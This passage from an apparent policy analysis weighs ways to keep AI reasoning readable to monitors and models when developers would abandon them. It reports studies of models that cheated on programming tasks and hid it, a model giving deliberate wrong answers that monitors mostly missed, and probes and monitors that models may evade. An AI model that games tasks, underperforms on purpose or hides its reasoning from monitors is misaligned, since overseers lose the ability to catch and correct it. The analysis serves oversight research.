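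Such a condition would apply to a foreign company buying Nvidia chips, but not to OpenAI running the same chips in Texas. The export controls the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 covered access to finished models, not the chips that trained them. Foreign buyers would have good reason to resent a rule that American companies didn't have to follow, and to order from Huawei instead. Chips already abroad are even harder to control, because the seller cannot take them back and most have no mechanism for blocking an opaque model. Leasing would preserve more control than selling. The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* reports that Nvidia is to hold the lease on a Texas data center that Anthropic will use, which could give Nvidia continuing influence over who uses the building.

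## Which mechanisms fail if latent reasoning clearly outperforms

A contract or law that keeps reasoning readable when an opaque design would cut costs by 17% may fail when the saving is 90%. Nobody knows how large the saving will be. The measured gains from looping are small or negative, but the median guess in the informal IAPS poll was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient.

### The same test for every mechanism

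The developer in the earlier examples spends $1.2 billion a quarter on reasoning. Switching to an opaque design saves it $200 million if that design is 1.2 times as efficient, $800 million if it is 3 times as efficient, and $1.08 billion if it is 10 times as efficient. The developer switches secretly if the saving exceeds the expected loss from being caught, and openly if the saving exceeds the certain loss from switching openly. The verdicts below are inferred from that model and its mostly invented figures, not from measurements.

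| Mechanism | What holds it in place | Gain of 1.2 | Gain of 3 | Gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Criticism, and the developer's own use of readable reasoning | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| Disclosure | Reputation, and evidence that rivals comply | Holds while rivals comply | Fails | Fails |
| Developers' pledge | A forfeit of $200 million a quarter, and cooperation | Holds | Fails | Fails |
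| Procurement | Lost government sales | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| Liability | Damages after accidents | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Mandate | Removal from one large market | Holds | Doubtful | Fails |
| Provider condition | Loss of chips, with payments still due | Holds | Holds if all large providers join | Doubtful |
| Treaty | Retaliation, and fear of losing control of AI | Holds | Doubtful | Fails |

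Liability abruptly stops deterring developers once latent reasoning saves enough money. In the earlier example, dropping readable reasoning raised the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 5% a quarter. If courts always found the developer negligent for switching, it would expect to pay $500 million a quarter in damages, more than enough to deter a switch worth $200 million. But under Learned Hand's formula, switching is no longer negligent once it saves more than the $300 million it adds in expected harm. Expected damages therefore drop from $500 million to zero at an efficiency gain of about 1.33.

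The mandate and the provider condition last longer because their sanctions would cost the developer more than its entire reasoning bill. If half of its $2.5 billion in quarterly European sales is profit, losing that market costs it $1.25 billion. Cheaper reasoning alone cannot make up that loss, so the developer would also have to sell more elsewhere. Assuming that its reasoning bill shrinks in line with its sales, leaving Europe becomes profitable if sales in other markets rise by about 29% when latent reasoning is cheaper by a factor of 1.2, 17% for a factor of 3, or 12% for a factor of 10. A company whose model reasons ten times as cheaply could probably increase its sales by 12%.

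Few developers would openly defy the companies that supply their chips, so a provider condition is more likely to fail because developers secretly switch to latent reasoning. If discovery cost a developer $5.5 billion, equal to two quarters of payments at the average rate Anthropic owes Amazon, the provider would need only a modest chance of catching it each quarter: 4% at a gain of 1.2, 15% at 3 and 20% at 10. However, nobody has yet distinguished a latent model from an ordinary one by its power use, so the provider would depend almost entirely on an outside evaluator.

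| Mechanism | How it fails | What would have to be true at a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Open exit | Readable reasoning is worth $800 million a quarter to the developer itself |
| Disclosure | Open exit | Customers abandon developers that report poor monitoring |
| Developers' pledge | Open exit, often through its own exit clause | Courts enforce a forfeit above $800 million a quarter, and no outsider is close behind |
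| Procurement | Open exit: a readable model for the government, an opaque one for everyone else | Buyers worth $6.4 billion a year apply the same rule |
| Liability | Open exit | Courts presume fault when a developer cannot explain an accident |
| Mandate | Open exit from the market, or secret internal models | Several large markets share the rule, and inspectors can find undeclared models |
| Provider condition | Secret switching | Chips can prove which program they run, and developers' own data centers need licenses |
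| Treaty | Secret state projects, then formal withdrawal | Each government thinks opaque models would endanger itself |

A mechanism that can't prevent a switch to latent reasoning may still be useful. Davies and Bearman want disclosure to inform technical and policy responses as monitoring weakens. It could do that even if latent reasoning brought a tenfold gain, but someone else would then have to impose the penalty for switching.

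### One rival that releases the others

A developer's commitment can include conditions under which the developer may weaken it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Critics objected to this provision in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). If OpenAI makes such an adjustment, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires it to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

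The provision covers safeguards against biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity risks, and risks from AI self-improvement. It does not mention readable reasoning. But the framework lets OpenAI argue that a misaligned model is safe because human and AI oversight would catch harmful actions, and much of that oversight consists of reading the chain of thought. A rival's release could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its own monitoring standard.

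These conditions are stricter than those in most exit clauses, but they would still allow monitoring to get much worse. If a rival's monitor catches 40% of harmful acts, a company that used to catch 95% could drop to 45% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is the main obstacle to this decline, but it weakens as more companies leave. If each opaque model brings a 2% chance of a severe accident in a year, five of them bring a chance of nearly 10%, although each developer could truthfully say it added at most two percentage points.

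Whether one departure spreads depends on how many departures each of the other developers waits for before leaving. In a group of five, the first might leave for its own gain, the second once one rival has left, the third once two have, and so on. All five would end up with opaque models, although four would have stayed if the first had. If the other four had each waited for two departures, the first would have left alone.

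The pressure to switch could also grow over time. Rodriguez argues that pausing for a month today gives a developer's rivals about a month's lead, but that once AI does all the work of AI research, those rivals could complete several months of research in that time. A developer with a less efficient readable model might fall behind in the same way. If switching is worth $200 million a quarter now and its value grows 20% each quarter, a $300 million forfeit would no longer deter switching after three quarters. Pledge members would have to keep raising the forfeit, and the developer closest to leaving would have the most reason to oppose each increase.

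### Lock-in and limits approached in small steps

A penalty that would have stopped a developer from switching may be too small to bring it back. Suppose the developer plans eight quarters ahead, saves $200 million a quarter with its opaque design, and would need a $3 billion training run to return to a readable one. Before the switch, any penalty above $200 million a quarter is enough. Afterwards, the penalty has to exceed

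$200 million + $3 billion ÷ 8 = $575 million a quarter

The difficulty of switching also protects readable reasoning at present, because developers have built their monitors and safety cases around text. That protection may be weak, since engineers can add a path for vectors late in a training run. A developer might therefore adopt an opaque design fairly easily and then find it hard to abandon. In the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a supporter of architecture rules adds that political interest is high now, which is another reason to settle the matter early. Another participant tentatively put the chance that designs with unlimited unwritten reasoning become a problem at 25%, but warned that the danger could then grow quickly.

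A developer can also become locked in without ever deciding to abandon readable reasoning. Six successive 1.2-fold gains multiply to almost threefold, but at each step the developer and its critics argue only about the latest gain. If a rule lets each model be up to twice as deep as its predecessor, depth can grow from 5,160 for the 60-layer model in the earlier example to 165,120 in five generations. That exceeds both of the thresholds proposed earlier, even though every model followed the rule.

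A fixed limit would stop gradual increases in depth eventually, but developers could still add a lot of depth before reaching it. Regular, externally verified reports of depth, which Redwood Research has requested, would let outsiders see the whole trend. A commitment could also require a review whenever a developer's deepest model was twice as deep as its deepest model when the commitment began, however small the individual increases.

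### Governments that want the capability

Procurement rules, mandates, treaties and any licensing of data centers all depend on governments, so they are poor backups for one another. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing together would be about 6%. If a single change in government policy determines whether all four fail, that chance is 50%.

The change could begin with an exemption for defense work. A defense ministry that believes a rival state has opaque models could pay a developer to build one under secrecy rules that keep the usual evaluators out. The developer would have trained engineers and a working design, and could argue that banning a commercial version only helps foreign competitors. The ministry might support the developer. Officials might even see unreadable reasoning as an advantage, because a thief would learn less from stolen logs.

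Governments also have reasons to want readable reasoning. Delaney and colleagues list both national security and public safety among the things monitoring could protect, and a general needs to know why an agent did something unexpected as much as a company does. A legislature could require an exempted model to undergo the same monitoring tests, in front of evaluators with security clearances, and have the exemption expire each year unless legislators voted to renew it. That would keep the exemption from becoming the norm unnoticed, though it would not help if legislators wanted the capability too.

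### What could replace readable text

The case for keeping a commitment to readable reasoning depends on how good the substitutes for oversight are. Readable text is useful because overseers have nothing equally good. If they had an adequate substitute, holding developers to text would impose the monitorability tax for little benefit, and that tax would be very large if latent reasoning brought a tenfold gain.

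*Inspecting the model's internal states.* In August 2026, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compared versions of a one-billion-parameter open model, including one that wrote out its reasoning steps and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, that reasoned in vectors. The researchers added a hint to a question, giving the correct answer as a user's guess ("I think the answer is 1020"), and asked monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. Some models had hardly reacted to such hints, so the researchers first trained all of them to follow the hints.

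Some monitors read text. For the latent models, the researchers produced that text with a logit lens, which applies the model's own method of choosing words to its intermediate vectors. Other monitors were probes, small classifiers trained to recognize the behavior from the model's internal activity as it answered. The scores below are AUCs on question sets the monitors had not trained on, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

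| Model | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Social questions, text monitor | Social questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the probes scored only a few points lower without the written steps. On social questions, even a monitor that could read the model's own steps did poorly. The two probably differ because following a hint in mathematics often left a visible contradiction. The final answer disagreed with the last written step in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed it, compared with 4% of the others. On a related set of everyday questions, the model could usually find plausible support for whatever the hint suggested.

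The study shows that latent reasoning does not always prevent testers from monitoring for a behavior they already know and can label. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because the models were tiny, the problems took a few steps, and the researchers did not test looped models or models trained under pressure to evade a probe. Testers also have to train a probe on examples of the behavior it is meant to detect, so it is a weak substitute for a person who reads a transcript and notices something unexpected.

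Translating a model's internal states into text would come closer to replacing the transcript. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that explains a model's internal activity in ordinary language without labelled examples (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An autoencoder learns to compress something and then rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is text.

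An explanation from any such method can be good enough for a machine to rebuild the vector from it and still mislead a human reader, so testers would have to check the explanations against models whose hidden motives they already knew. SIM-CoT comes with a decoder trained to turn each of its vectors into a written step, but the August study found that on everyday questions the decoder produced the same empty phrase, beginning with "People", for every vector. On mathematics, it did no better than the simpler logit lens.

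*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes designing a model so that its structure reveals what it is doing, with dangerous skills kept in separate parts. A general "commander" would send each token to an ordinary module or to specialist ones, such as those for virology or hacking, and a final module would combine the results. The commander would contain labelled parts for deception, long-term planning and avoiding detection. A monitor would record which parts were active and raise an alarm when, say, those for virology and deception were active together at unusual levels.

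To keep the skills separate, developers would label the training data and freeze or restrict the other parts of the model while it learned from dangerous material. They must never penalize the model for setting off the monitor, or it may learn to do the same work elsewhere. Watts and Sokol have run no experiments, but they cite an overhead of about 6% for a related method and would consider anything below 10% encouraging in a first test. If a latent model three times as efficient as a readable one needed 6% more computing to keep its skills separate, it would still be about 2.8 times as efficient, so developers would have little reason to resist the design. But the monitor would show only which skills the model was using, not what it planned to do with them. A model might also combine harmless skills in a dangerous way without activating any labelled module.

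*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, a proposal from a project with Geodesic Research, takes the opposite approach from looping. It would train a model to stop a forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. This would leave less room for hidden computation and make the model write more. The model could still use every layer on difficult tokens, so its maximum opaque serial depth would not fall. Generating the longer text would also take extra compute.

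*Training a model to write more informative reasoning.* This doesn't replace text, but it could make staying readable cheaper. For each question, Bakker and Anwar sampled several pieces of reasoning and the answer that followed each one. They rewarded a piece of reasoning according to

log (probability of the answer given this reasoning ÷ average probability of the answer given all the sampled reasoning)

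divided by the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average of 0.2, the ratio is 4 and the reward is positive. If it is equally likely whatever the model wrote, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. A separate penalty discouraged the model from changing which answers followed from a given text, which made it costly to give words private meanings.

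The researchers tested this on an open model with 120 billion weights that they had first trained to reason briefly. On graduate-level science questions, the further training restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% and kept 73%. They also retrained a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Cheating fell from 86% of attempts to 27%, and the share of cheating that a monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

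Suppose brief but uninformative reasoning costs half as much as full reasoning. If a developer can keep 80% of that saving with a readable model, the model costs 60% of the original bill, and the gain from giving up readability falls from a factor of 2 to 1.2. In the table above, several mechanisms that fail at 2 work again at 1.2. However, this method restores only part of the monitorability, and it doesn't help a readable model match a latent design that uses no text.

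In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe how hints, added evidence or pressure to deceive had affected their answers. All three training methods generally improved monitoring. Like Bakker and Anwar's results, these come from controlled experiments, and nobody has shown that the improvement holds in a frontier agent with a strong reason to hide something.

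### Whether a temporary commitment could backfire

None of these substitutes is ready to replace reading the chain of thought, which seems a good reason to keep it for now. But if the commitment later collapses, overseers could face a sudden jump in efficiency. Suppose latent designs begin 1.2 times as efficient as readable ones, and small experiments increase that ratio by half each year. After three years of restraint, latent designs would be about 4 times as efficient. If the commitment then collapsed, every developer could apply its full computing power to them at once. Overseers would face a fourfold jump where they might have faced several smaller steps, and they would have no experience with opaque models at that scale.

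Three more years of readable reasoning would still be worth having. Researchers could study models they understand fairly well, use them for important safety work under close supervision, and learn to interpret internal states before anyone depends on them. The commitment also keeps models less capable during those years than they would otherwise be. It makes the later change more sudden, but it doesn't necessarily make the models that follow more powerful.

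The reply seems stronger the more developers use the time. Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside researchers work on monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the present one fail. A developer that only waited would take on most of the backfire risk and get few of the benefits. Members of an agreement could reduce the jump by raising the depth limit in stages and by allowing some contained experiments with latent models from the start. Both precautions work only if the agreement ends in an orderly way, because members would have no time to raise the limit in stages if the pledge collapsed when one rival left.

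### A commitment that ends when a substitute passes a test

Developers could agree in advance on what would end the commitment. A clause might read:

> The depth limit will rise from 100,000 to 1 million when an independent tester finds that monitors catch hidden sabotage in a latent model at a rate no more than five percentage points below their rate for the readable models of 2026, with the same rate of false alarms. The tests will include kinds of sabotage that the monitor's designers have not seen, and models that have practiced evading a monitor. The developer will publish the monitoring method before the limit rises. If a later and more capable model fails the test, the old limit returns for the next model.

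Such a clause could make the commitment easier to keep. A developer that saves $800 million a quarter by leaving would gain $16 billion over five years. If it expects a substitute to pass within a year, it would gain only $3.2 billion by leaving early. Losing $5 billion in deposits and cooperation would be enough to deter it from leaving for the one-year gain, but not for the five-year gain. The clause also gives every member a commercial reason to pay for research on monitoring latent models.

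The clause should use named models from before the decline in monitorability as its baseline, and it should also set a minimum detection rate. If it compared latent models with the latest readable ones, a developer could pass because readable models had become harder to monitor. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate wrong answers, so a substitute could match that rate and still be almost useless.

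The choice of score matters almost as much. Many monitoring tests estimate how often the monitor catches answers that a hint caused. Fu and colleagues prove that a common estimate gives only the top of the range of possible values. If a model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it, the hint must have caused at least half of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers might then be catching all the ones the hint caused, or as few as 20% of them. In one test of a trained model, a score based on the top of the range rose by about 12 points while one based on the bottom fell by 6. An expiry test should use the score based on the bottom of the range.

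Testers would also need a lot of data. If monitors catch 90% of sabotage attempts by both kinds of model, testers would need roughly 450 attempts from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the catch rate for the latent model is no more than five percentage points lower. A two-point margin would take about 2,800 from each. Varied and realistic sabotage tasks are hard to write, and developers could train on any that leaked.

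The main problem is that somebody has to build a forbidden model to find out whether such models are safe to permit. Tests on small latent models wouldn't settle this, because a monitor that works on them may fail on larger ones. The agreement could license one near-frontier test model, trained in a secure facility, with its weights under the tester's control. But its developer would learn how to build such models before anyone else, and might be unwilling to delete the test model if it failed but was very capable. The other members could share the cost and the results to reduce the developer's advantage, but this would also spread the knowledge of how to build such models.

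Pressure on the tester would grow with the efficiency gain. With a gain of 1.2, a member could wait a few more months without much complaint. With a gain of 10, every member would want the substitute to pass, and the competition the commitment was meant to restrain would become a dispute over whether 84% was close enough to 90%. A tester whom the members could not dismiss and a rule that a failed test leaves the limit in place would help, but not much if the members could leave.
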